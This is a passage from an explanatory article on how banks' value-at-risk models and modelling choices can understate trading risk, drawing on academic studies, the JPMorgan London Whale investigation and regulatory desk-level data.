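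Monte Carlo often gives the higher VaR, though a bank can lower the result through its inputs. Suppose a bank holds two positions, each with a VaR of $50 million on its own, and profits are normally distributed. The combined figure is

VaR = √(50² + 50² + 2 × ρ × 50 × 50)

where ρ is the assumed correlation between the two. A correlation of 0.5 gives $87 million and a correlation of 0.2 gives $77 million, or 11% less.

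### The length of the data window

Take a bank that uses historical simulation with four years of data, or 1,000 trading days. On its current positions, daily results would have had a standard deviation of $20 million in three of those years and $50 million in the fourth, a year of turmoil. VaR is then roughly the tenth-worst loss in 1,000 days. Nearly all of the ten worst days fall in the turbulent year, so VaR is the loss that the bank would have exceeded on 10 of that year's 250 days, or 4% of them. In a normal distribution that point lies 1.75 standard deviations below the mean:

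with the turbulent year: 1.75 × $50 million ≈ $88 million

without it: 2.33 × $20 million ≈ $47 million

Dropping one year from the window cuts VaR by almost half. With a capital multiplier of 3, the market-risk charge falls from about $830 million to $440 million.

The turbulent year can drop out of the window because time has passed or because the bank has shortened the window. A shorter window can also raise the estimate. If the turmoil was in the most recent year, a bank using only that year would report 2.33 × $50 million, or $116 million. A bank that wanted a low figure would therefore prefer a short window in calm times and a long one just after a shock. Switching between them at those moments would be more suspicious than keeping to either.

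### Ten days directly, or one day scaled up

Multiplying a one-day VaR by √10 to get a ten-day VaR assumes that daily results are independent. The true ten-day figure is larger if losses tend to follow losses, and smaller if markets tend to reverse. For a one-day VaR of $100 million, the √10 rule gives $316 million, but the ten-day VaR is $344 million if the correlation between each day's result and the next is 0.1, and $286 million if it is −0.1.

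Direct estimation does not assume independence, but it has very little data. A year contains only 25 separate ten-day periods, far too few to locate the worst 1%, so banks use overlapping periods that share most of their days. The direct estimate can be higher or lower than the scaled one, so a supervisor cannot tell from theory alone which one a bank would pick to reduce its capital requirement.

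### The choices of 17 large banks

In *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks*, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026) examined how these choices affect the figures banks publish. Their detailed estimates come from a 2024 draft, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova's *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*. The researchers collected VaR, exceptions and model descriptions from the reports of 17 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2019, which gave up to 928 quarterly observations. They compared VaR under different methods, allowing for each bank's size and profitability and for market volatility. Some versions of the comparison also included bank and quarter effects like those Begley and colleagues used.

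In the draft, Mariathasan and colleagues estimate that reported risk is 10% to 50% lower under the less conservative choices. Those percentages are coefficients on the logarithm of VaR. Converted to actual percentage changes, they range from roughly 10% to 40%. The table gives the converted figures for the main versions of the analysis. The last column is for a bank whose equity falls from 6% of its assets to 4%, a drop of about one standard deviation in the sample.

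| Choice linked to higher VaR | VaR without it | Exceptions with it | Fall in its likelihood when equity drops from 6% to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo simulation | 10% to 26% lower | from no difference to 57% fewer | 10 to 14 percentage points |
| Publishing only a one-day VaR | 12% to 43% lower | 38% to 70% fewer | 12 to 13 points |
| More than one year of data | 41% to 43% lower | 38% to 45% more | 8 to 13 points |

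The draft's headline figure on capital is that low-equity banks are 30% less likely to choose conservatively. This is also a coefficient on a logarithm, so it means the probability falls by about 30 percentage points when the equity ratio falls by 63%, a far larger drop than most banks experience. The figures in the last column are more realistic and still substantial, since banks used Monte Carlo in only 42% of the observations.

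The evidence on simulation method is the most coherent of the three, because banks using Monte Carlo reported higher VaR and, in most versions of the analysis, had fewer exceptions. But banks seldom switch method, and the estimate depended on the few that did when the researchers included both bank and quarter effects. The difference in VaR was then significant only at the 10% level, and it was no longer significant when they also controlled for the holding period.

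The length of the data window has the largest estimated effect, but the study design is weakest for this estimate. Only Morgan Stanley changed its category during the period, moving from four years of data to one in 2019, so the estimate comes almost entirely from comparing different banks. A bank with a long window may report a higher VaR because it runs a riskier trading book. Banks with long windows also had more exceptions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more data made their models more accurate. Mariathasan and colleagues attribute the extra exceptions to the financial crisis, when calm years in the window held VaR estimates down. But when they left out 2008 and 2009 and included quarter effects, banks with long windows still had about 35% more exceptions.

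The holding-period result needs the most careful interpretation. The variable records whether a bank published only a one-day VaR, but a bank may calculate a ten-day VaR for its supervisor without publishing it. When a bank published only the one-day figure, the researchers multiplied it by √10, so they are comparing their own scaled numbers with ten-day numbers from other banks or other years. US banks, about a third of the sample, have had to calculate ten-day VaR explicitly since 2013, so part of the change over time reflects regulation.

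The link with exceptions is another reason for doubt, because banks count exceptions against one-day VaR, and the method they use to reach a ten-day figure should not directly affect the count. Something else about these banks, or about the years in which they published only one-day figures, must account for the 70% difference. The draft is also inconsistent about equity. According to its introduction, low-equity banks avoid calculating ten-day VaR internally, but in its estimates, banks with less equity were more likely to publish a ten-day figure. The estimates fit the argument about saving capital, because the published ten-day figures were lower.

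In the abstract of the published version, Merrouche and colleagues keep the general findings and add that banks using historical simulation, the softer method, had higher actual market risk while reporting lower risk. Their lower reported risk therefore can't be explained by lower actual risk.

A bank could make these choices with little risk of a penalty. Banks in the sample averaged 0.35 exceptions a quarter, and only about 0.2 from 2011 to 2019, while the higher multiplier begins at five a year. A bank with one exception a year could double its count and stay well inside the green zone. Mariathasan and colleagues found no significant link between the simulation method and the chance of a penalty in most versions of the test. Banks with long windows were 5 percentage points more likely to be penalised. The researchers call this effect economically insignificant, but it seems large compared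 with the average chance of a penalty, which was 8%.

### What a link with capital can prove

Lower equity is associated with less conservative methods in all six versions of the test. Strategic underreporting would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not show that anyone at a bank compared two results and chose the lower one.

One rival explanation is cost. Monte Carlo simulation needs more computing power and more specialists, and a bank that is losing money may cut both. Another is the bank's line of business. A bank that sells many options has more reason to use Monte Carlo, and its business may also affect how much equity it holds. Bank fixed effects account for lasting differences between banks, but not for a change of business that coincides with a fall in equity. The estimates are also probably less precise than they look. Each bank kept its method for years, so the 868 observations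 of simulation method represent only a few dozen decisions. The researchers allowed for correlation among banks within a quarter but not within each bank over time, because 17 banks are too few for the usual correction.

Model changes reflect banks' decisions more directly. Mariathasan and colleagues found 252 changes that needed and received supervisors' approval, and about 60% of them lowered capital requirements. The imbalance may partly reflect banks correcting models that were too cautious, as many were. Banks with less equity were less likely to adopt a stricter model and no more likely to adopt a looser one. The researchers suggest that weak banks asked for looser models more often and that supervisors turned them down, but they observed only the approved requests. Weak banks may instead have put off model changes that would raise their capital requirements.

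If supervision restrains banks from using their models to lower reported risk, the link between a bank's equity and its choice of method should be weaker where supervisors have fewer banks to watch. The link was weaker there for simulation method and the data window, but stronger for the holding period. Colliard (2019), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, calls the underlying difficulty a "hidden model" problem, which supervisors can reduce through costly audits of banks' models.

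To establish intent, an investigator needs evidence of what the bank believed. Trading portfolios rarely provide it, because outsiders cannot tell what the bank's candid estimate would have been. Loans are easier to study because several banks may lend to the same borrower, which allows their risk estimates to be compared, and because the interest rate each bank charges partly reflects its own view of the risk.

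### The same problem in credit-risk models

Since the mid-2000s, the Basel II reform has allowed large banks to use their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default to calculate how much capital they must hold against loans. Under the formula, a higher probability means a higher capital requirement.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared banks' risk estimates for US syndicated loans. Several banks share each loan, so differences between their estimates for a borrower cannot come from one bank having lent to safer companies. Banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities for the same borrowers. Their 2014 working paper put the largest gaps between banks' portfolios at about 1 percentage point, enough to raise the capital ratio on a typical loan portfolio by as much as a third. The low-capital banks' estimates also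 explained less of the interest rates on their loans, which suggests that the banks relied on other information when setting those rates.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) compares German loans made under internal models with loans still under the old rules while the models were being phased in. In the working-paper version, the banks' estimates understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under internal models defaulted more often than loans under the old rules, yet needed less capital. Banks also charged higher interest on them. A model built in good faith on data from calm years could have missed the defaults of the financial crisis, but that would not explain why the same bank priced the loans as riskier. The gap between the interest rates and the reported risk is the best statistical evidence that banks knew more than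 they reported, although a loan officer's judgement can affect the interest rate without being included in the bank's model.

In *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights*, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014) studied 115 banks in 21 developed countries and compared risk-weighted assets, the total on which capital requirements are based, with total assets. The ratio fell after supervisors approved a bank's internal model, and it fell most at weakly capitalised banks and where supervision was weak. This evidence covers many more banks but is less direct, because regulators expected internal models to lower requirements for safe loans, and banks with safe loans had the most reason to apply.

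In *A comprehensive view on risk reporting*, Abbassi and Schmidt (2018) used German supervisory data to show that when the risk in a bank's trading book rose, the bank reported lower credit risk on its loans, especially if it had little capital. A riskier trading book does not make a borrower safer, so better measurement does not easily explain the result.

These studies strengthen the market-risk evidence that banks model risk strategically. They do not show how large the effect is for VaR, because supervisors can check a VaR model against 250 daily results a year, while loan defaults take years to accumulate.

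### JPMorgan's new model in January 2012

JPMorgan Chase's London Whale trading loss is unusual because investigators could read the bank's internal messages. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its findings in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), two months after the bank issued the *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013). According to Compliance Week, the Senate staff spent nine months on the inquiry and reviewed nearly 90,000 documents, including emails and transcripts of phone calls.

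The losses arose in the bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Late in 2011, senior managers told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which would lower the capital it needed. Closing positions would have been expensive, so the traders added new ones that were supposed to offset the old ones. By the end of March 2012, the net amount of debt that the contracts covered had grown from $51 billion to $157 billion.

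The CIO's VaR limit was $95 million, and the whole bank's was $125 million. In mid-January the CIO exceeded its limit and pushed the bank over the bank-wide limit for four trading days in a row. Risk managers asked for a temporary increase to $105 million for the CIO and $140 million for the bank until the end of the month. They explained that a better model was close to approval, and the CIO estimated that it would reduce VaR by 44%. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved the higher limit for the bank.

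The new model took effect for 27 January. The CIO's VaR for that day was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one. The switch cut the CIO's use of its permanent $95 million limit from 139% to 69%, with no change in positions. The traders now had room to add to the portfolio, and they added to it during February and March.

### Spreadsheet errors and other breached limits

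The bank's task force found that the analyst who built the new model had never developed a VaR model before and had too little support. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff had to copy data from one to another by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new values instead of their average. If a rate moves from 100 to 110, the correct result is 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would give 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%. The task force judged that this error probably halved the measured volatility and lowered VaR.

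The bank's reviewers had approved the new model after only limited backtesting. In April the bank told investors that the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter had been $67 million. On 10 May it returned to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million.

The portfolio had other limits besides VaR, including limits on how much the CIO could lose if credit markets moved by a small set amount. The new VaR model did not lower the measures of those potential losses. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate findings, reports that one group of measures had reached about 270% of the permitted amounts by February. Ina Drew, who ran the CIO, agreed to raise the limit, writing that she had "no memory" of it and that it was outdated. A notice of 17 April recorded an excess of 1,074% after 71 days in breach. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of CIO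 limits and warning levels in the first four months of the year.

A separate calculation estimated an extreme loss over a full year at $6.3 billion. Insider Monkey reports that a senior CIO risk manager dismissed it as "garbage". The CIO also had no limit on concentration, so the traders could build positions too large to sell without moving the market against themselves.

Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013) quotes the Senate subcommittee, which wrote in its report that JPMorgan's breaches of its risk limits "were largely ignored or ended by raising the relevant risk limit". In January JPMorgan raised the limit and changed the model within two weeks.

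### The mismarked positions

Traders also influenced the reported losses. Many credit derivatives have no single market price, only a range between what dealers will pay and what they will accept. The CIO had normally valued its positions near the middle of that range. From late January its traders increasingly chose values at the favourable end, and by mid-March one of them had recorded a difference of $432 million between the reported values and the midpoints.

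The generous valuations were a different form of misreporting from the model change, but they could weaken the same checks. Such valuations can prevent a bad day from counting as an exception. They also delay when a trader reaches a stop-loss limit.

After listening to recorded calls, the bank concluded that it could no longer rely on the traders' valuations. In July it restated its first-quarter results, reducing revenue by $660 million. Losses on the portfolio eventually reached $6.2 billion.

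### Motive and the bank's account

The documents show that CIO staff wanted a lower VaR and knew, before the new model was approved, that it would produce one. They also show that managers used the expected reduction to justify a higher limit in the meantime. The bank's task force accepted that CIO staff had pressed for a quick decision, and thought this pressure might have led the model reviewers to overlook operational flaws.

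The claim that the CIO adopted the model to escape its limit is an inference. In a passage that Naked Capitalism reproduces, the subcommittee describes traders, risk staff and analysts attacking the existing measures and proposing changes "to lower risk results". The website goes further and calls the new model part of an effort to cover up the breaches. But work on the model had begun in 2011, before the January breach. The bank said that the traders and risk staff thought the old model was too conservative and that new capital rules required an updated one. Bogan's *The human factor* quotes Dimon, who attributed the losses to "errors, sloppiness and bad judgement".

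These accounts are partly compatible. People who believe a model overstates risk may also welcome the room a lower figure gives them, and they may check it less carefully than a higher one. The spreadsheet mistake fits that pattern, and neither investigation showed that anyone made it on purpose. The mistake alone could have cut VaR by about half, so the drop from $132 million to $66 million does not show how far anyone meant to lower it.

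The evidence of intent is stronger for the mismarking, because traders discussed the gap in recorded calls and one of them kept a record of it. Whether they acted on their own initiative or under pressure from managers remains disputed. US prosecutors charged two former CIO employees with hiding losses, then dropped the case in 2017 because they no longer trusted the testimony of Bruno Iksil, the trader the press had nicknamed the London Whale.

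Whether a change to a bank's risk model counts as strategic underreporting depends on what the bank had reason to believe. In January, managers could point to analysts who sincerely thought the old VaR was too high. By early March, they also had the $6.3 billion estimate and weeks of breaches on other measures, but on 13 April the bank still gave investors the $67 million VaR figure.

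## Positions that carry risk the measure does not count

A trader can take on more risk while staying within a limit, even when the risk model is sound and nobody has altered it. Value-at-risk (VaR) does not measure the size of losses beyond its percentile. Expected shortfall includes those losses, which removes much of this problem but not all of it.

### Small gains and a rare, very large loss

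Suppose a position earns $1 million with probability 99.5% and loses $500 million with probability 0.5%. A trader could create it by selling a digital option, a contract that pays a fixed sum if a stated event occurs and nothing otherwise. The position's expected value is

0.995 × $1 million − 0.005 × $500 million ≈ −$1.5 million

so the bank should refuse it. But the loss is rarer than 1 in 100, so the 99% VaR shows a gain of $1 million and the position uses up none of the trader's limit. The worst 2.5% of cases consist of the 0.5% with the large loss and another 2% with the small gain, which makes the 97.5% expected shortfall

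(0.005 × $500 million − 0.02 × $1 million) ÷ 0.025 ≈ $99 million

The next table shows what happens when the trader adds more of the same.

| Position | Chance of a large loss | 99% VaR | 97.5% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0.50% | gain of $1 million | $99 million |
| Two independent copies | 0.998% | gain of $2 million | $198 million |
| Three independent copies | 1.49% | loss of $498 million | $298 million |
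| One copy, three times the size | 0.50% | gain of $3 million | $298 million |

Adding a third independent copy of the bet raises the chance of at least one large loss above 1%, and VaR jumps by half a billion dollars. If the trader instead triples a single bet, VaR still shows a gain. The VaR limit therefore favours the concentrated position, which loses $1.5 billion in 1 case in 200, over three separate bets that lose that much in 1 case in 8 million. Expected shortfall flags both positions but rates them as equally risky.

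The backtest is little help here because it counts exceptions regardless of size. If the trader renews the single position every day, the desk averages 1.25 large losses a year. In 29% of years it has none and reports a profit of $250 million. The bank finishes about 99% of years in the green zone, including years in which it loses $1 billion.

### Options that lower VaR and enlarge the worst losses

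A bank can change the risk of a whole portfolio in a similar way. A put option pays when a price falls below a set level, and *Optimal Risk Management Using Options* works out which put reduces VaR most for a given cost. A bank that only buys puts is hedging, but one that pays for them by selling other puts can lower its VaR while increasing its largest losses.

A bank with normally distributed profits and a VaR of $100 million might want to report $80 million. It could buy a put that reimburses it for losses beyond $80 million, and raise the money by selling puts that pay out when the same portfolio loses more than $100 million. If every option is priced at its expected payout, the bank must sell about 3.6 puts for each one it buys.

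If the original portfolio loses between $80 million and $100 million, the bank now loses $80 million. Each dollar the portfolio loses beyond $100 million costs the bank $3.60. The new VaR is correctly calculated at $80 million, but the loss that the bank exceeds on 1 day in 1,000 has risen from $133 million to $198 million. Expected shortfall hardly changes, from $100.5 million to $101 million, so the trade would not help the bank under a limit based on that measure.

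### Trading on errors in the estimate

The discussion so far has assumed that the model describes the whole distribution correctly. But models estimate volatilities and correlations from past data, and a trader may know where those estimates are out of date. Ju and Pearson (1998), in *Using Value-at-Risk to Control Risk Taking*, showed that such a trader can choose positions whose VaR estimate is too low and so take more risk than the limit permits.

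Suppose two markets each have a true daily volatility of 1%, but recent data give estimates of 0.8% for the first and 1.2% for the second. The estimates are right on average. A trader with a VaR limit of $10 million who puts everything into the first market can take a position with a true VaR of $12.5 million. The bias comes from choosing the lower estimate, as it does when a bank picks the lower of two defensible models, but here the trader chooses between positions rather than models.

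Ju and Pearson considered three assumptions about the trader's motives and behaviour. VaR estimates were too low under all three, and in some circumstances the bias was very large. Suppose, as a stylised example, that a desk trades 50 unrelated markets with equal volatility, and the model uses 250 days of data. A trader who knew the true volatilities and correlations could find a portfolio whose VaR estimate was about 43% too low, and so hold about 1.75 times the permitted risk. With 10 markets, the estimate would be about 17% too low.

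Ju and Pearson point out that biases also arise unintentionally, when someone with no special knowledge uses the estimated volatilities and correlations to choose a portfolio. If the trader in the stylised case looks for the lowest estimated risk, he or she will tend to choose markets where the estimates happen to be too low. The resulting VaR is about 20% too low with 50 markets and 4% too low with 10.

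No trader knows the true values, so the larger figures are upper bounds. A trader can more easily tell the direction of an error. The mathbabe blog post *Black Scholes and the normal distribution* (2013) describes one case. Traders price options to allow for extreme market moves, but the VaR calculation for the same options still assumes that the underlying risks are normally distributed. A trader can compare the two and see which options' risk the VaR model understates.

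Unlike the rare-loss trade, this kind of gaming shows up in backtests. With VaR 43% too low, losses would exceed it on about 9% of days. A backtest of the desk would soon reveal that, but a backtest of the whole bank might not if the errors at different desks offset each other.

### Why a cautious investor may leave the worst cases uninsured

A VaR limit can make the worst losses larger even when the trader isn't reckless and the risk estimate is accurate. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) models an investor who dislikes risk, can buy or sell insurance against any market outcome, and must limit the chance of falling below a set level of wealth to, say, 1%.

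Insuring against a crash costs more than insuring against an equally likely mild fall, because everyone wants money most in a crash. The limit allows the investor to miss the floor in 1% of cases, and the cheapest way to comply is to leave the worst 1% uninsured, since those cases cost the most to insure. The investor buys just enough insurance to keep wealth at the floor in all the intermediate outcomes. Paying for this insurance reduces wealth in every other outcome, including the worst 1%.

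In one of their numerical cases, an investor starts with $1 and has a floor of $0.90 after a year. Without the VaR limit, the investor would end below the floor in about 28% of cases and would lose at least 55% in the worst 1%. With the limit, the investor misses the floor in only 1% of cases but then loses at least 60%. The limit makes losses below the floor rarer, as its wording requires, but it makes the worst losses larger, and those matter most to a regulator worried about bank failures.

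Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected size of losses, valued at the market price of insuring them. Under that rule, the investor partly insures the worst cases and loses less in them than an investor with no limit.

Later work narrows the problem. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* finds that it is less severe when prices can jump, because a VaR-limited investor then buys more protection. Basak and Shapiro's investor also faces a limit only on wealth at the end of the year, whereas a bank recalculates VaR as its positions change. Cuoco and colleagues showed in 2008 that a VaR limit applied throughout the period can reduce the investor's exposure in every state of the market, according to Armstrong, Brigo and Tse's *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020).

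### Traders who do not bear the largest losses

Most traders have a stronger reason than Basak and Shapiro's investor to neglect extreme losses, because the bank bears those losses. If the trader in the opening example receives 5% of profits and pays nothing towards losses, the position earns the trader an expected $50,000 and costs the bank an expected $1.5 million. Brigo told Risk.net that "beyond a point the trader or investor has nothing else to lose" (*The danger of ignoring trader behaviour in risk management*).

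Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, model a trader with an S-shaped utility curve, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Each extra dollar gained or lost matters less to the trader than the one before. Armstrong and Brigo prove that, in standard market models, neither a VaR limit nor an expected shortfall limit lowers the best expected utility this trader can reach.

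The proof uses a digital payoff like the one in the opening example, with a loss that becomes larger and rarer. Suppose the limit is an expected shortfall of $10 million and the trader wants to gain $20 million whenever the loss does not occur. All three positions in the table exactly meet the limit. The fourth column gives the trader's expected pain if pain grows with the square root of the loss in millions of dollars.

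| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | 97.5% expected shortfall | Chance × square root of loss | Chance × square of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $55 million | $10 million | 0.074 | 30 |
| 0.1% | $730 million | $10 million | 0.027 | 533 |
| 0.01% | $7,480 million | $10 million | 0.009 | 5,595 |

As the loss becomes rarer, the trader's expected pain shrinks towards zero while the possible damage to the bank grows without bound. The last column illustrates the remedy Armstrong and Brigo propose, a limit that weights large losses more than proportionally. The third position uses almost 200 times as much of this limit as the first. Such a limit would be hard to apply because the result depends mainly on the probability of events that have never happened.

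The trader also has to pay for the $20 million gain by selling protection against the rare event. This need for financing distinguishes VaR from expected shortfall more sharply than the theorem does. Selling protection with an expected payout of $1 against a very rare event adds $1 ÷ 0.025, or $40, to 97.5% expected shortfall. The premium lowers expected shortfall dollar for dollar, because the trader receives it in every outcome. So an expected shortfall limit fails to constrain the trader at all only if buyers pay more than 40 times the expected payout. Under a VaR limit, any premium is enough, because the rare payout adds nothing to measured risk.

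Armstrong and Brigo's proof relies on the price of protection rising without bound, relative to its expected payout, as the insured event becomes more extreme. This is true in the Black–Scholes model, the standard model of option prices, whenever the stock's expected return differs from the interest rate. But the ratio of price to expected payout may reach 40 only for very extreme events. With values that Armstrong and colleagues use in their illustrations (an expected return of 15%, a volatility of 25% and an interest rate of zero), one-year protection costs at least 40 times its expected payout only for events rarer than about 1 in 6 billion, and no bank could find buyers for that. Investors may pay more for crash protection than this model implies, but the theorem is still a much stronger objection to VaR than to expected shortfall.

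Expected shortfall can also miss risk because the bank has to estimate it. If the bank uses historical simulation with 250 days of data, an event with a daily probability of 1 in 1,000 will be missing from the data 78% of the time. The premium a trader earns by selling protection against that event then appears as a steady gain, and the limit does not restrain the trader, whatever the premium. The current Basel standard reduces this problem by calibrating expected shortfall to a period of stress, but a trader can still sell protection against something that did not happen in that period.

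### How closely trading desks resemble the model

Armstrong and Brigo assume that traders can buy and sell options on any outcome, that the risk limit applies only to the final result, and that the traders' only other constraint is a budget. They concede that the first assumption is unrealistic, and expect the infinitely bad results in their theory to be merely very bad in practice. They leave it to risk managers who rely on expected shortfall to show which features of real markets make that measure effective.

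Banks check limits at least daily, so the second assumption does not hold either. Armstrong and colleagues examined a limit that applies continuously. Such a limit effectively restricts a trader who can deal only in the underlying asset, such as a share, if the asset's Sharpe ratio (its expected return above the interest rate, divided by its volatility) is below a certain bound. With a zero interest rate, the bound on the annualized ratio for a one-day 99% VaR is 2.33 × √250, or about 37. The stock in their illustrations has a ratio of 0.6, so the condition is easy to meet.

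The limit works in this case because it caps position size. To reproduce a digital option by trading the share, the trader would need an ever larger holding as expiry approached with the price near the trigger, and the cap prevents that. The cap does not remove the incentive to gamble after losses, since the trader in the model takes the largest permitted position whenever the portfolio is in deficit.

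An expected shortfall limit again fails to restrain a trader who can deal in derivatives. Armstrong and colleagues argue that by repeatedly replacing one short-lived digital option with another, the trader can meet the limit at every moment and still raise expected utility without bound. VaR and expected shortfall limits are therefore weakest for desks that trade many options. Real options markets do restrain such a trader, because selling protection on a large scale lowers its price and buyers must believe that the bank can pay.

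The assumption of no other constraints is the furthest from practice. Desks commonly also have limits on notional size (the face amount of their contracts), on losses in stress scenarios and on concentration in one market. A notional limit of $50 million on digital options would cut the opening example to a tenth of its size. A stress test that includes the event shows the full $500 million, however unlikely the event is. Chase used stress tests alongside VaR in the 1990s to cover abnormal markets, according to a description quoted by Glasserman (1999). Risk.net reports that the newer Basel rules also impose a capital add-on for exotic instruments.

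These limits cover some of the risk that the measure leaves out, but a trader who knows the scenarios can work around them too. If the stress test assumes a 20% fall in share prices, a position that loses money only after a 25% fall will pass. The limits also depend on managers to enforce them, and managers at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office failed to do so.

Daily results can reveal some risks. NC State's *Poor risk management* recounts that Goldman Sachs reviewed its mortgage business in December 2006 after the business had lost money ten days in a row. A position built to game VaR would give no such warning, because it makes money every day until the large loss.

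### Evidence that traders do this

The case for this kind of gaming is almost entirely theoretical. Ju and Pearson, Basak and Shapiro, and Armstrong and Brigo all derive what a trader or investor would do under stated assumptions, but none of them tests the prediction against bank traders' positions. The Risk.net article has no data on those positions either.

Basak and Shapiro suggest that their model might explain the large losses at banks and hedge funds in August 1998, when VaR was in wide use. Jorion (2002), in *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems*, gives reasons to doubt this explanation. Commercial banks held far more capital than the rules required, so the VaR-based capital charge did not restrict them, and hedge funds and investment banks were not subject to it. He regards VaR's failure to measure the size of losses beyond it as a well-known limitation.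 But his argument is about capital requirements, so it does not rule out an effect from internal limits on individual traders.

Berkowitz and O'Brien's results for the same period show that the question is hard to settle from a bank's total profits and losses. When losses exceeded VaR at two of their banks, the average excess was far larger than the third of a standard deviation that a normal distribution implies. Traders who took positions with rare but large losses would produce that pattern. So would honest traders in a market where extreme moves are common, or a VaR model that adjusted slowly to the turmoil of 1998. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need each desk's positions and limits to check whether traders moved into risks beyond the percentile as they neared their VaR limits.

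## Whether trading desks cluster just under their limits

US banks have to report each trading desk's daily value-at-risk (VaR), risk limits, positions and profits to the Federal Reserve. If desks often shaped their figures to avoid a breach, many should report a VaR just below the limit. Published results from these data do not show general clustering under VaR limits. The typical desk uses about a quarter of its limit, and desks that trade US government bonds reduce their positions as they use more of their limit. The results are less informative about the few desks that come close to a VaR limit, and about other kinds of limit.

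### How to detect bunching

Bunching is an excess of observations just on the favourable side of a threshold, compared with a smooth distribution. Economists have looked for it among taxpayers, for example, who may keep their income just below the point where a higher rate begins. To apply the method to trading, a researcher sorts desk-days (one desk on one day) into narrow bands of limit utilisation, fits a smooth curve to the bands well away from the limit, and extends it through the bands near the limit. Then

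excess mass = observed desk-days just under the limit − desk-days the curve predicts there

Suppose the curve predicts 60 desk-days between 95% and 100% of the limit and 50 between 100% and 105%, but the data contain 100 and 10 respectively. The excess mass below the limit is 40 desk-days, and 40 are missing just above it, as one would expect if desks that were about to breach ended up just below the limit instead. If days were independent, chance would typically move a count of 60 by about 8, so an excess of 40 would be strong evidence of clustering. But a desk's use of its limit is similar from day to day, and a single desk that stayed at 98% for two months could produce the whole excess.

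Even a real spike does not prove misreporting, because traders also produce one when they sell positions to stay within the limit, as intended. Exceptions, which are days when losses exceed the reported VaR, can help separate the two cases. Cutting positions leaves their rate at 1% of days. A desk that reports 99% utilisation when the true figure is 110% has understated its VaR by 10%, and with normally distributed profits it should have exceptions on 1.8% of days. A researcher would need well over a thousand desk-days from the spike to detect this difference reliably.

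### What gaming, caution and flexible limits predict

If traders game the measure, desks that would honestly report using 100% to 110% of their limit instead report slightly less than 100%. The distribution of reported utilisation then has a spike just under the limit and a gap just above it.

A cautious desk stays well below its limit, because VaR rises with market volatility even when nobody trades. A desk using 95% of its limit will breach it overnight if volatility rises by just over 5%, while a desk using 25% can withstand a quadrupling. If traders want to avoid breaches, desks should be far below their limits on most days, with no spike just under the limit.

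Flexible limits also prevent a spike. If managers raise the limit whenever a desk gets close, as JPMorgan's did in January 2012, the desk spends little time just under it, even though the limit doesn't restrain its risk-taking. The absence of a spike is therefore evidence against widespread gaming of VaR, but not evidence that limits work. To distinguish flexible limits from cautious trading, a researcher has to check whether limit increases tend to follow high utilisation.

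### Limit utilisation at 1,114 desks

The data exist because of the Volcker rule, part of the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010. The rule bars banks from most trading on their own account but lets them make markets, which means standing ready to buy from clients and sell to them. Banks with large trading operations report on every desk so that supervisors can check compliance.

In a July 2026 presentation, *Cross-Asset Limit Allocation of Trading Desks*, Bräuning, Du and Stein used these reports to study 1,114 market-making desks at 16 banks from 2016 to 2023. They measured each desk by the share of its VaR limit it used in its median month. The median desk used about 25%, a quarter of desks used less than 11%, three-quarters less than 37%, and nine-tenths less than 48%. In more than 5% of desk-months, the desk used over two-thirds of its limit.

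Widespread gaming would not produce this distribution, but a small spike could still be hidden in the upper tail. The researchers' summary figures replace the most extreme values, including all those above the 95th percentile, with less extreme ones, and the axis of their histogram is marked only up to 80%. Their analysis of limit changes covers about 39,700 desk-months, so the top 5% is about 2,000. If the tail thinned smoothly, perhaps 100 of those would lie between 95% and 100% of the limit. Finding 500 there would be a striking spike, but they would make up little more than 1% of the sample.

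From one month to the next, 84.1% of limits stayed the same, 7.9% rose and 8.0% fell. Bräuning and colleagues note that changes need managers' approval, but at that rate the average desk still got almost one increase a year. There were about 3,000 increases, more than the roughly 2,000 desk-months in the top 5% of utilisation. If the increases went mainly to desks near their limits, they could have removed a spike in desks just under their limits, but the totals do not show which desks received them.

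Banks also have ordinary reasons to change limits. Factors common to a whole bank in a given month explain about a third of the variation in limit changes, which suggests that many changes come from decisions above the desk. Banks also moved risk capacity to where there was more business when rivals closed desks in one type of asset, such as municipal bonds. A one-standard-deviation increase in the closed desks' VaR limits led the remaining banks to raise their own limits for that asset by about 15% and cut limits for other assets by about 14%.

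### Treasury desks near their limits

*Risk-averse Dealers in a Risk-free Market* (Li, Petrasek and Tian, 2025) uses daily data on a smaller group of desks to study how traders respond to higher utilisation. It covers 18 desks at 10 large banks that made markets in US Treasury securities between January 2015 and March 2023. Average utilisation was 30%, the median was 26%, and utilisation was 40% or less on three-quarters of desk-days. VaR limits stayed the same on 99.5% of days.

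The researchers estimated how a desk's positions changed after high utilisation, allowing for lasting differences between desks and for anything that affected all of them on the same day:

change in log(position) = β × log(utilisation) + desk effect + day effect + error

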